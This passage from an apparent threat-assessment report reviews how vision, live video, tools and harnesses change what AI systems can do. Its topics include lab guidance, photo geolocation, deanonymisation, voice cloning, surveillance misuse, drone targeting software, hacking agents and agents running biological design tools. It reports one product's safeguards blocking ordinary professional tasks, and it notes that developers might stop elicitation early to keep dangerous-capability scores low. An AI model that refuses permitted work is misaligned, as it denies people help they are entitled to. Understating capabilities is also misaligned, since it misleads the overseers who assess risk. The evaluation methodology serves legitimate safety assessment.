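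*LabOPBench* (2026), which falls between the two, tests open-ended laboratory judgements based on images and the experimental context. Experts wrote the marking scheme for each question. An assessor could adapt such questions to the three-way test by replacing the images with descriptions.

Safeguards also affect these measurements. Lau and colleagues could not evaluate Claude Fable 5 because its safety measures blocked most of the requests, even though the tasks were ordinary professional work. The product therefore gave almost no help, however well its model could interpret the pictures.

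### Smart glasses at the bench

A photograph helps only if the user knows when to take one. Smart glasses remove that requirement by sending the system a continuous view of the work.

*LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether existing models could follow such a view. Seven researchers recorded more than 200 videos of their own laboratory work, mostly two to ten minutes long, and experts marked the steps and mistakes in them. Four models then had to write out the procedure shown in a video or find what had gone wrong, and five experts scored the answers from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at writing out the procedure, scoring 2.86. The leading models scored only about 2 on finding mistakes. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

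The team then trained its own model on laboratory videos and reports that the largest version detected errors with over 90% accuracy, outperforming GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test used about a tenth of the videos, which the team had kept out of training. That would be only around 20 of its own recordings. Even so, the result suggests that the low scores of general models are not a lasting limit, because a developer with suitable recordings can train a model for this skill.

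There is less evidence on whether the glasses make people better at the work. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes early trials in the laboratories that built LabOS. After a week of training with the system, junior scientists carried out a procedure on cells with results the team considered indistinguishable from those of experts. "I couldn't tell the difference as a professor," Cong told the magazine. The article gives no figures for either group. Kourosh Darvish, a University of Toronto researcher who was not involved in the project, called the direction promising but said the field needed common standards for validation.

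Lin and colleagues provide a more detailed comparison from a Harvard cleanroom, where people make tiny electronic devices. Their system, APEX, uses goggles that stream video to several linked AI agents. One agent describes the equipment and the user's actions in each frame. Another identifies the user's current step in the written procedure. A third compares the user's actions with the expected ones and displays a warning or the next instruction.

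Novices with the goggles completed an etching procedure about as well as experienced users, while novices who had only a manual often failed to finish or did the steps in the wrong order. In a coating task, novices with the goggles produced a film of the right thickness on the first try, while those with the manual either failed to make a continuous film or missed the target thickness by a wide margin.

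Sight may not have caused all of these large differences. The comparison group had a manual and no AI system, so the goggles supplied live instructions as well as vision. A text chatbot that gave one instruction at a time might have reduced the differences. The paper also plots the progress of individual users, so it is a demonstration rather than a trial that could measure the average benefit.

The goggles also depended on experts. Lin and colleagues had recorded experienced users carrying out the same procedures, in some cases including their hand and eye movements, and APEX used these recordings to guide the novices. Someone trying to cause harm would need comparable recordings of the work in question, or a system that could manage without them.

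### What live video and voice could add

Live video shows a model the order and timing of events, which a single photograph can't, so in principle the system can warn the user before a mistake is complete. Lin and colleagues staged four kinds of error in the etching procedure, including starting before the set-up was finished and stopping too soon. APEX detected them with an average accuracy of 96%. Ordinary language models that received only the current frame did worse by 26% to 60%, depending on the error. Most of APEX's agents run on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, so much of the improvement probably came from the software that kept a record of earlier steps, which by the definitions used here is part of the system rather than the model.

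Speed limits how much of this works in practice. LabOS sends video to its model in pieces of five to ten seconds. That is quick enough for the model to detect that somebody has left a sample too long, but a slip of the hand may be over before the model receives the footage. Models may also detect a failure without identifying when it happened. *LabRobFail* (2026) tests them on videos of robots failing in a chemistry laboratory. Four small, openly available models correctly answered 47% to 60% of questions on detecting a failure, but only 6% to 14% of questions on when it happened. A model that can't identify when a failure happened has trouble telling the user which step to repeat.

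LabOS accepts spoken commands so that people can ask for help while their hands are busy or need to stay sterile. *Egocentric Co-Pilot* (2026) describes glasses for everyday use that combine live video with speech. In a user study, people completed more tasks and were more satisfied with the glasses than with leading commercial assistants. The study tested general assistance rather than laboratory work, and it evaluated the video, speech and software together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

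Models can also produce video for the user. *LabInstruct* (2026) has 204 tasks in which a model receives a picture of a workspace and an instruction, and must generate a video of the step being carried out there. Such a video could show a beginner a movement that is hard to describe in words. The benchmark scores the videos but does not test whether anyone learns from them.

No published study seems to have measured how much live video helps a novice who can already send photographs, or how much voice adds to either. *SciVideoBench* (2025) uses 1,000 multiple-choice questions on films of research experiments to measure how well models understand finished recordings, but it doesn't test how well they help the person doing the experiment. A study to measure this would give groups of novices the same model and written procedure. One group would type, another would also send photographs, and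 a third would wear a camera, with and without speech. Until someone runs that study, an assessor who adds live video to a threat model has to use a wide range for its effect, starting at no effect beyond that of photographs.

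## Testing what perception adds to tracking people and guiding machines

Perception is a much larger part of finding somebody, imitating their voice or steering a machine towards them than it is of laboratory work, where a model's ability to see images helps a person with individual steps of a longer process. It is also easier to test, because an assessor can measure how far a model's guess about a photograph's location is from the right place.

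### Where a photograph was taken

Models infer locations from much the same clues as people do. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* describes how Radu Casapu, a master's student, locates a picture of a road. GeoGuessr is an online game in which players guess where a street scene is. A red roof and white walls suggest Spain or Portugal to Casapu, and trees that look like eucalyptus narrow this to northern Portugal or Galicia. He chooses Galicia because the flat, wide signposts are common in Spain but not in Portugal. *Not Where You Think* (2026) tested models on 525 ordinary photographs without location data and found a similar pattern. Broad features gave a rough location, and the paper attributes most of the precise guesses to small local clues.

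In early 2025, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* that many models had a median error below 300 km on single images from Google Street View. Access to tools reduced the error by up to 30.6%. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 models and found that they performed poorly on generic street scenes but were 61% accurate on images resembling social media posts.

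Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a test on 6,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The models had no search tools or location data. The company compared their results with those from competitive GeoGuessr games.

| Model or players | Median error | Guesses within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
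| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| GeoGuessr players, top division | 151 km | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr players, Gold division | 1,714 km | not given |

The comparison with people is rough because the players saw street scenes rather than Flickr photographs, and they could look around and move. Anthropic doesn't offer the two Mythos models to the general public, so Opus 5 and Kimi K3 are better guides to what an ordinary user could do. Kimi K3 has open weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run it without the developer's supervision. Its median error is almost the same as Sonnet 5's, but it gets within 1 km far more often, which matters more to somebody trying to find a particular person.

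### Letting the model look around

Two benchmarks let models explore Street View, and their results seem to conflict on whether models beat people. *GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) used 1,200 locations in 100 cities. The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, had a median error of 5 km, compared with 996 km for six volunteers with beginner to intermediate experience of the game. But every location was within two miles of a city's listed coordinates, so a model that named the right city was almost certain to be within a few kilometres. Gemini named the right city 50.1% of the time, just enough to make its median error very low.

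*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models with finalists from the GeoGuessr world championship. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned an average score equivalent to a location error of 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged the equivalent of 70 km. Models easily beat casual players but had not caught up with the best players in this test.

The benchmarks also differ on whether exploring helps. Gemini's median error in GeoAgent was 118 km with four fixed views and 5 km when it chose where to look. In GeoGuesser Bench, most of the models that Mao and colleagues retested did better when they could turn and zoom but not move. Opus 4.8's score improved to the equivalent of about 110 km. When movement was allowed, many models had used up their 40 steps moving around and never answered, which counted as zero. GeoAgent allowed only eight actions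 and then took the model's current best guess.

Web search also had mixed effects. It raised the scores of seven of 13 models on the championship rounds, but Gemini 3.5 Flash spent so many steps searching that it scored zero on all 42. An assessor who adds a tool and sees no gain should check whether the model ran out of steps before concluding that the tool is harmless.

None of these figures translates directly into the chance of finding someone's home. Photographs from the same street share many clues, so ten of them don't give a model ten independent chances. If they did, Mythos Preview would place at least one within 1 km 93% of the time, but the user still wouldn't know which guess was right. A stalker may also already know the victim's city and need only the street. In tests by Mao and colleagues, the five models best at naming places got the street right in 27% to 46% of cases and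 the country right in 82% to 89%.

### Putting a name to a face or an account

To identify a stranger from a photograph, a system usually has to compare it with other material, such as web search results or a register of faces. The model can then check the results against other clues in the picture. Evidence on how well general models do this with faces is limited, and the better evidence comes from text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) gave agents written descriptions based on people's posts, with names removed, and found that the agents could identify people by searching the web without human help.

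Anthropic tested a related skill, linking accounts that belong to the same person, on 200 simulated sets of social media posts. A typical set had about 37,000 words and would take a person about 2.5 hours just to read. Mythos Preview completed its assessment in about 11 minutes. This difference in speed probably carries over to real people, but the accuracy scores may not, because the posts were artificial.

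A photograph would add clues to a search of this kind, but the text studies can't show how many more people it would identify. An assessor could measure this by running the same agent on consenting volunteers with text alone, then with photographs, and then with a face search tool as well. Comparing the last two results would show how much of the danger comes from the face search tool rather than the model.

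### Voices that pass for real people

Voice impersonation depends on producing speech as well as hearing it. A text-to-speech program generates a voice clone, synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters received automated calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) also cites recent scams against businesses and political leaders.

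Listeners can mistake a voice clone for the person it imitates, and they can also mistake it for a human recording. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes an experiment with clones of more than 200 speakers. Listeners judged the clone and the real speaker to be the same person in about 80% of trials, and they correctly identified recordings as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Clones were less convincing in *VIPBench* (Tang, 2026), where listeners who compared a clone with its speaker's real voice thought they were hearing two people 41% of the time. Differences in the software or the listeners may explain the gap.

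*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls. On average, participants did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones, and they often mistook real people for machines. People can't rely on their ears to detect a fake voice, but the experiments don't show how many would send money. A worried parent who expects to hear their child's voice may be easier to fool than a volunteer comparing recordings. A cautious employee might hang up and call back.

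### Footage nobody has time to watch

Governments and companies record far more video than their staff can watch. At Google's token rate for video, a day's footage from one camera is about 22.7 million tokens. At a hypothetical price of 20 cents per million tokens, a model could process it for about $4.50, while a person would need three eight-hour shifts to watch it.

Cheap tracking can still produce unreliable results. Suppose a million people pass a city's cameras and ten of them are wanted. A system that flags 90% of the wanted people and 1% of everyone else would produce nine correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Staff would once have had to check every alert. A general model could do some of that checking, but it might repeat the first system's mistakes if both relied on the same blurred picture.

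The documented cases mostly involve text and records rather than footage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance operations that the company found among its users and blocked. An Iranian group analysed 155,216 tweets and identified 39 opposition accounts. A Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Another Iranian user had Claude design parts of a surveillance platform that combined licence-plate recognition with the interception of identifiers from mobile devices.

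The largest case was in Mali, where a single consultant used Claude to build a platform for the state intelligence service. It covered about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks, and it could identify people by voice when they changed SIM cards and match them against the national biometric register. Claude wrote software for the platform but did not listen to the calls. The finished platform ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not turn it off.

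### Robots outside familiar conditions

A vision-language-action model controls a robot directly. Developers usually start with a model that handles pictures and text, add a component that produces control signals, and train the combined model on recordings of robots at work. The robot can then follow an instruction such as "put the sponge in the pot".

Reliability has improved quickly, at least in developers' own tests. In mid-2025, *SAFE* (2025) reported that most leading models succeeded 30% to 60% of the time on real robots with unfamiliar instructions. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) tested four household tasks. The best model, π0, succeeded about 72% of the time under standard conditions and somewhat less often with unfamiliar objects, while two others succeeded only about 13% of the time under standard conditions. *Beyond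 Data Scaling* (2026) reports 92.5% for a newer model on short, familiar tasks. The model scored 82.5% on longer tasks with unfamiliar objects, counting partial credit for unfinished work. Each task had only ten trials.

Even with a 92.5% chance of success on each task, a robot would complete ten such tasks in a row only 46% of the time, assuming the outcomes are independent.

These tests took place in laboratories. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) warns that success on familiar tasks doesn't show that a robot can cope when the lighting, the table and the surrounding objects all change at once. Results may not carry over from one laboratory to another. An older control method called ACT succeeded 48% of the time in the 2025 household tests but 18% in *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), which used different tasks.

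Models that control robots seem to struggle more with movement than with understanding. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) tested models on 50 simulated tasks and found that in unfamiliar scenes they often formed a sensible plan but failed to carry it out. A model's answers about a picture are therefore a poor guide to what a robot using that model could do.

### Drones that run on software a model wrote

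A general model can also contribute to a weapon by writing its flight software. In Anthropic's drone tests, models wrote and improved software that controlled a simulated drone. Claude Opus 5's software hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle in 80% of launches and a moving one in 47%. The rate fell to 8% when the vehicle was hard to see against its background. No model consistently succeeded in the settings with camouflage, decoys or an evading vehicle. Across all nine settings, Opus 5's software hit the target in 20% of 540 launches and Kimi K3's in 1.6%.

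The simulation was simpler than a battlefield in some ways, but the models also worked without the internet, human help or ready-made tracking equipment. Anthropic therefore regards the results as a lower bound. Evidence from real projects is more limited. A small Russian team used Claude to work on software for a swarm of armed drones designed to choose targets, including people, and attack without human approval. The team ran the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. A group in Yemen used Claude to work on guidance software and then test-fired a rocket, but the test apparently failed. Anthropic notes that the people in its weapons cases already had the hardware and relevant expertise.

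### The case for blaming specialised systems

One view is that a general model adds little to what a determined buyer could already do. Governments had face recognition, licence-plate readers and guided weapons before general models could process pictures, and the older tools often work better. When the investigative group Bellingcat ran 500 geolocation tests in June 2025, Google Lens, an image search tool, outperformed most of the language models. Some military drones have a dedicated target-tracking module, and Anthropic acknowledges that such a module would remove the main cause of failure in its harder tests.

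The advantage of older tools may not last. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Bellingcat repeated its test two months later and found that Google AI Mode, which uses a language model, was the best tool overall. A stronger reply is that older tools do only part of the work. A face recognition program does not read a suspect's posts, translate them, compare them with travel records and write a report. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) notes that linking anonymous data to real people used to require expertise, custom engineering and a lot of tedious work, and that agents can reduce this need.

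The Mali case supports both sides. Identifying people by voice and matching them against a biometric register are established specialised techniques, and the intelligence service needed access to the phone networks, which no chatbot could provide. But one consultant did engineering work that would normally take a team. *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Axios, 2026) reports that none of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models.

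A general model that recognises faces adds little if an actor already has a good face recognition program. The model's main contribution to the whole system is to connect specialised tools and do the work around them. To measure that contribution, an assessor should give two groups the specialised tools, give only one of them the general model, and compare their cost, time and errors. Anthropic states that its own tests don't measure uplift directly.

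### Harm to one person and harm to millions

Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* lists covert surveillance and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) among the immediate risks of photo geolocation. There is strong evidence that models have the abilities needed for harms on this scale. Several independent teams have found that models locate ordinary photographs well, and listening tests consistently show that people are bad at detecting cloned voices. There is much less evidence on how many more people are harmed because general models have these abilities.

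Mass surveillance can harm a whole population, for example by making it dangerous to organise or protest. Anthropic's cases are good evidence that state agencies already use general models for this work, although the cases come from one company's account of its own users. They are weaker evidence about what perception adds, since the models mostly wrote software and analysed text. A government can tolerate errors that would ruin a laboratory experiment. If 10,000 false alerts each lead to a police visit, people may stop protesting even if the system rarely finds the right person.

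The evidence is weakest for large numbers of autonomous weapons. It consists mainly of simulations and unfinished projects, and a group would still need materials and factories to build the weapons. Large numbers can make up for poor aim, since 5,000 drones with a 20% hit rate would be expected to hit 1,000 targets. But drones running the same software share its weaknesses, so camouflage or jamming that defeats one may defeat them all.

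## Testing what software tools add to the same model

Claude Opus 5 more than doubled its score on VIALS when it could use code to examine images, with no change to the model. Assessors can make the same comparison for tools unrelated to images, such as web search, a memory of earlier steps or protein design software.

### Changing one thing at a time

In a fixed-model comparison, the assessor keeps the model, tasks and marking the same and changes one part of the system. For example, the assessor might turn on web search, let the model run code, keep its notes between steps, allow more attempts or connect a specialised program. If the score differs by more than chance would explain, the change to the system caused the difference.

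Tools can be worth more together than separately. Suppose the student's spectrophotometer has a known fault, and a model has to correct 100 sets of readings for it, with these invented results:

| Tools | Sets corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Web search | 25 |
| Code | 30 |
| Web search and code | 70 |

With search alone, the model finds the manufacturer's correction but makes mistakes when applying it to hundreds of numbers. With code alone, it does the arithmetic reliably but has to guess the correction. An assessor who added the separate gains of 5 and 10 to the baseline of 20 would expect 35 from the full system, which achieves 70.

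Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten tools have 1,024 combinations. Ablation requires fewer tests because it starts with all the tools and removes one at a time. The separate effects it measures don't sum to the combined effect either. In this example, removing search reduces the total by 40 sets and removing code reduces it by 45, although the two tools together add only 50.

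### Compute-equivalent gain

A tool that adds ten points to a mathematics score isn't necessarily as powerful as one that adds ten points to a general knowledge score. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such improvements. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, to get the same improvement without the tool. The calculation has four steps:

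1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the tool.
2. Measure the performance p* of the same model with the tool.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the tool.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues give the example of Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so the tools improved performance on these tests by as much as increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Teaching the model to use the tools took about 0.1% as much compute as its original training.

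The review also covered improvements that involve no tools, such as better instructions and ways of choosing between several answers. Most of the improvements had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and some were above 20. The extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The cost of running the model often stayed the same but sometimes rose a hundredfold.

The largest figures need care. If every doubling of training compute adds s points to a score, a tool that adds Δ points has a compute-equivalent gain of

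2^(Δ/s).

If doubling the training compute adds 5 points to a test score, a 15-point improvement is equivalent to using 8 times the compute. The same improvement is equivalent to about 33,000 times the compute if each doubling adds only 1 point. A huge multiple may therefore mean only that extra training hardly helps on that test. This probably explains why Davidson and colleagues calculated a multiple of more than 3,900 for training a model to follow instructions.

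These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues worked from other teams' published results on models from 2023 or earlier, and they had little confidence in any single figure. The unit also has no sensible value for some tools, because no amount of training would tell a model today's temperature in Paris or give it a laboratory robot's ability to move liquids. But the difference in cost they identified still matters for threat models. They cited an estimate of about $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4, which few organisations could afford, whereas many people can afford to connect a tool to a finished model.

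### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players must discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and their score depends on how many actions they need compared with people. The games don't test any dangerous skill, so the results can be discussed in full. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's flagship model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

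The two headline scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, published scores and total costs for each setting, which allow a stricter comparison:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness: score and approximate cost | Provider Adapter harness: score and approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
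| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

The harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one request to the next. With the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning, which users can't read, and compacts long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

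OpenAI had already run into this problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with a summary, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI changed both settings at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

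The model's score improved because it could build on what it had already worked out. Neither setting gave it new information about the games, so the lower score understated what the same parameters could do.

ARC Prize argues that using the same minimal harness for every company gives a fair comparison between models. OpenAI prefers tests that use the same settings as its products. ARC Prize has the better case for ranking models, and it now publishes both results. The higher score is the relevant one for a threat model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call.

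Many news reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored about 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. Changing the harness added another 36 points for Astra at the maximum setting, and might have added more if the scale didn't stop at 100.

### Cheap improvements to a hacking agent

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how much an attacker with very little money could improve an agent. They used a small open-weight model and 36 security puzzles from a competition for high school students. With its original scaffold, the agent solved an average of 58% of the puzzles on a single attempt. The team then spent the equivalent of eight hours on one high-end chip, which cost less than $36, improving the agent without a stronger model or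 outside expertise. Its success rate rose to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%.

Changing the number or length of attempts, the agent's instructions, its training or its workflow could each raise the score. Part of the largest gain came from counting a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. This scoring is realistic when an attacker can try again unnoticed, but in a live network a failed attempt may change the target or alert its defenders. Cheap modifications helped less when the agent had only one chance.

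Repeated attempts are especially useful in these puzzles because the agent learns immediately whether it has succeeded. It gets no such feedback on a proposed protein design. Someone may have to make the protein and test it, so checking a hundred designs may take a hundred experiments.

### Turning plans into commands

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) kept the model fixed and changed how its plans were carried out. They built 40 test networks of 22 to 50 machines and gave Claude Sonnet 4 five trials of up to 75 minutes on each. In one version, the model wrote detailed commands itself. In the other, it chose broad tasks, and conventional programs built on specialist knowledge carried them out.

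The model reached at least one of its targets in 3 of the 40 networks when it wrote its own commands and in 37 when it had the extra layer. A network counted if the model succeeded in at least one of five trials. With the layer, the model succeeded in all five trials in 28 networks and reached every target in 9.

Further tests on ten of the networks showed where the improvement came from. With the full layer, ten models each succeeded in six to nine networks. When the team removed the broad tasks and left only more detailed ones, no model succeeded in any network. Without the services that kept track of the network for them, models succeeded in one to five fewer networks. Smaller models with the layer also did better than larger models without it.

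Most of the difference in this experiment therefore came from the layer, which is expert knowledge in the form of software. An expert has to write it first, but a less capable model may then be able to use it. The networks had no defenders, and the team used only publicly known weaknesses, so 37 out of 40 is not an estimate of the success rate against a real company.

Both studies used models that are now old. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims much better cybersecurity results for Astra, including 100% on a test called ExploitBench. On another test, ExploitGym, the software developer Simon Willison lists OpenAI's scores as 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the improvement on ExploitBench is unclear because sources disagree about Sol's score. Willison gives 78.5%, while TNW reports that OpenAI changed its published figure from 5.5% to 11.5%. All of these scores come from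 OpenAI, and they put Astra's lead on ExploitBench at either about 20 points or nearly 90.

Even with that uncertainty, an assessor shouldn't cite 3 out of 40 as evidence that current models need a specialist layer. Assessors also have to consider how much an attacker would spend. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on offensive security puzzles rose steadily with spending, whereas the strongest models came close to their best results on defensive investigations within about 20 tool calls. A test with a small budget would therefore underestimate agents' offensive abilities more than their defensive ones.

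### Agents that operate biological design tools

Biological design tools can be hard to use without training. The user has to choose a suitable program, prepare the data, set the options and fix errors. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a general model could reduce the expertise people need to use existing tools, even if it did not advance biology.

In June 2026 the research organisation RAND published *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), which tested this possibility using agents built on seven models. Four were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and three had open weights.

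The team first asked the agents to name a suitable tool for a task. On 32 plain questions about what tools do, six of the seven agents scored above 80% when they could choose from a list. On 29 questions that described a specific and potentially risky project, many scores were between about 30% and 70%. Refusals and content filters caused some of this drop in the commercial models, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The second set contained different questions, so the added context may not be the only cause of the drop.

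The agents then had to operate two programs, one that scores mutations in viral proteins and one that designs new proteins. Agents that attempted the tasks could generally complete them, but most couldn't do so every time. When they failed, they had usually explored the software sensibly but made a single mistake, such as using incomplete data. Grok 4.3 often assumed that the design program couldn't run on the computer provided, despite instructions to the contrary. Lee and colleagues think a supervising user could have corrected many of these errors.

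Giving an agent more biological information didn't reliably help. In one design task, agents did worse as their instructions became more detailed, apparently because the details distracted them from a second data source they needed. This makes it hard to predict how much an actor's own expertise would add to an agent's performance.

The results are good evidence that the difficulty of choosing and running a biological design tool no longer reliably stops beginners. They are much weaker evidence about the quality of the designs, because the team made none of the proteins in a laboratory. In tests with a harmless protein that glows green, agents that didn't receive a list of the parts essential to its function often preserved only some of them, so a correctly run program can still produce a useless protein.

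A similar problem occurs in data analysis. In *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, the newsletter writer acribbs cites a benchmark in which agents often chose the right tools and calculated valid intermediate results but then submitted conclusions the data didn't support.

Lee and colleagues also didn't measure uplift, because they had no human comparison group. They installed the programs in advance, removing a step that might stop a beginner, but they didn't allow follow-up questions that might have helped one. A study of uplift could give three groups of novices the same harmless design problem and program. One group would have only the manual, another would also have a chatbot that gives advice, and a third would have an agent that operates the program. Laboratory tests of the proteins would show whether the agent improved the designs or only produced them faster.

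### Failed elicitation and refusals

Failed elicitation is easy to miss. OpenAI looked more closely at GPT-5.6 Sol's result because it seemed odd that a model that had solved hard mathematical problems and finished a Pokémon game would fail at simple puzzles. A developer testing for a dangerous skill may have no such clue. Everyone also hopes for a low score on such a test, so the developer has less reason to check whether the harness was at fault.

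Refusals cause a similar problem. Singer and colleagues could not test OpenAI's GPT-5 models because safeguards blocked the requests. In RAND's tests, two of the models that Lee and colleagues expected to be among the most capable, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, declined most of the tasks involving viral proteins. These refusals are evidence about the products' safety, but counting them as failures would understate what the models can do. The scaffold can also affect refusals. Opus 4.7 declined some attempts to redesign the harmless glowing protein, but only in the second of RAND's two scaffolds.

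### Leaked answers

If the answers to a test were in a model's training data, the model may score well without any tools, so the tools will seem to add little. Web search may seem to add a great deal if it simply finds the answers online. Assessors who test search therefore need to read the agents' logs to check where the answers came from.

Singer and colleagues suspect that models do well on public hacking puzzles partly because solutions have been published, and warn that their own test networks may end up in the training data of later models. ARC Prize scores models on a semi-private set of games partly for this reason. Lee and colleagues have not released their questions about tool selection. When they asked agents to reproduce a published calculation, they first removed the results from the documents they supplied.

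### Unequal budgets

Published scores often come from tests that allow different numbers of attempts. Wei and colleagues list the settings that earlier assessments used for security tasks. A joint test of OpenAI's o1 by the UK and US government institutes allowed 10 attempts at each task, OpenAI allowed 12 for o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By the formula for repeated attempts, the same model, with a 10% chance of success on each attempt, would score 65% with 10 attempts and 96% with 30.

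Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number and length of attempts until the score stops improving, and publishing evidence that it has. *Beyond Success Rate* instead compares agents by cost, which shows what an actor with $10 or $1,000 could achieve. This is easier to use in a threat model than a single score.

The adapter was the better harness and also cost less at every reasoning setting, so unequal spending doesn't explain Astra's results. On the games that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. It would still have done better under a fixed budget, because the model didn't have to use tokens working out the same game again.

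Developers also choose which conditions to report. According to TNW, OpenAI changed five figures in its launch announcement for Astra after publishing it, and two Stanford researchers use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under new conditions until the score improves. When the tests measure dangerous abilities, developers may instead be tempted to keep scores low. A company that wants to release a model could stop improving the scaffold while the score is still low, so it should report how much effort it put into raising the score.

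### When a better model makes a scaffold unnecessary

A scaffold that compensates for a model's weakness helps less as that weakness shrinks. Astra handles the Standard harness's limited memory much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but it still gains a lot from the adapter.

Singer and colleagues tested how much of their specialist layer a model could replace. When agents running on Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced all of the layer's programs, the system failed on all three test networks. When an agent replaced only one program, the system could still succeed on all three, depending on the program. A stronger model might replace the rest, and the version without the layer would then improve enough to close the gap between 3 networks without the layer and 37 with it.

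Astra's behaviour in PRO-LONG, another ARC-AGI-3 harness, supports the same conclusion. PRO-LONG lets a model write and run code in an isolated environment, and Astra used it to build planners, search programs and other tools for each game, so nobody had to write them in advance. An older model can reach a similar level with more help. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

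Astra could use its planners only because the harness gave it somewhere to run them, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as "the combined performance of the model and its tools." Better models can replace the know-how in a scaffold, such as a specialist's sequence of steps or a ready-made planner, but not access to a computer, a private database or a network. To judge how long a tool will matter, an assessor needs to know whether it provides know-how or access.

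A tool can also become more valuable as models improve. Davidson and colleagues observed that many improvements work only once a model is large enough. The VIALS results fit this pattern, since code greatly helped the leading models but not the weaker GLM-4.6V.

A measurement of what a tool adds may be out of date as soon as a new model appears, so the assessor has to repeat it. If removing the tool hardly lowers the new model's score, restricting access to the tool will no longer do much to prevent misuse.

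## Judging what an AI-run laboratory can do

Software tools can produce a design, but a person or a machine still has to do the experiment. In the hypothetical comparison of three systems, an automated laboratory raised the number of attempts from three to thirty. Recent experiments provide better evidence on how many attempts such a laboratory can make, what work it suits and how much human help it needs.

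Closed-loop experimentation is older than language models. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* traces it to Adam, a robot first described in 2004, which formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them itself. Its successor, Eve, searched for drugs. A language model makes such machines more flexible because a user can describe a new task in ordinary words, and the model can work from the manual of an instrument it has never used.

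### Coscientist and ChemCrow

In 2023 two teams connected GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to chemistry equipment. One of them, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, built Coscientist, whose planner could search the web, run code, look up equipment manuals and start experiments. According to *AutoLabs*, a later paper on similar agents, the planner broke a goal into smaller tasks and sent commands to cloud laboratories and liquid handlers, which are robots that measure and transfer liquids.

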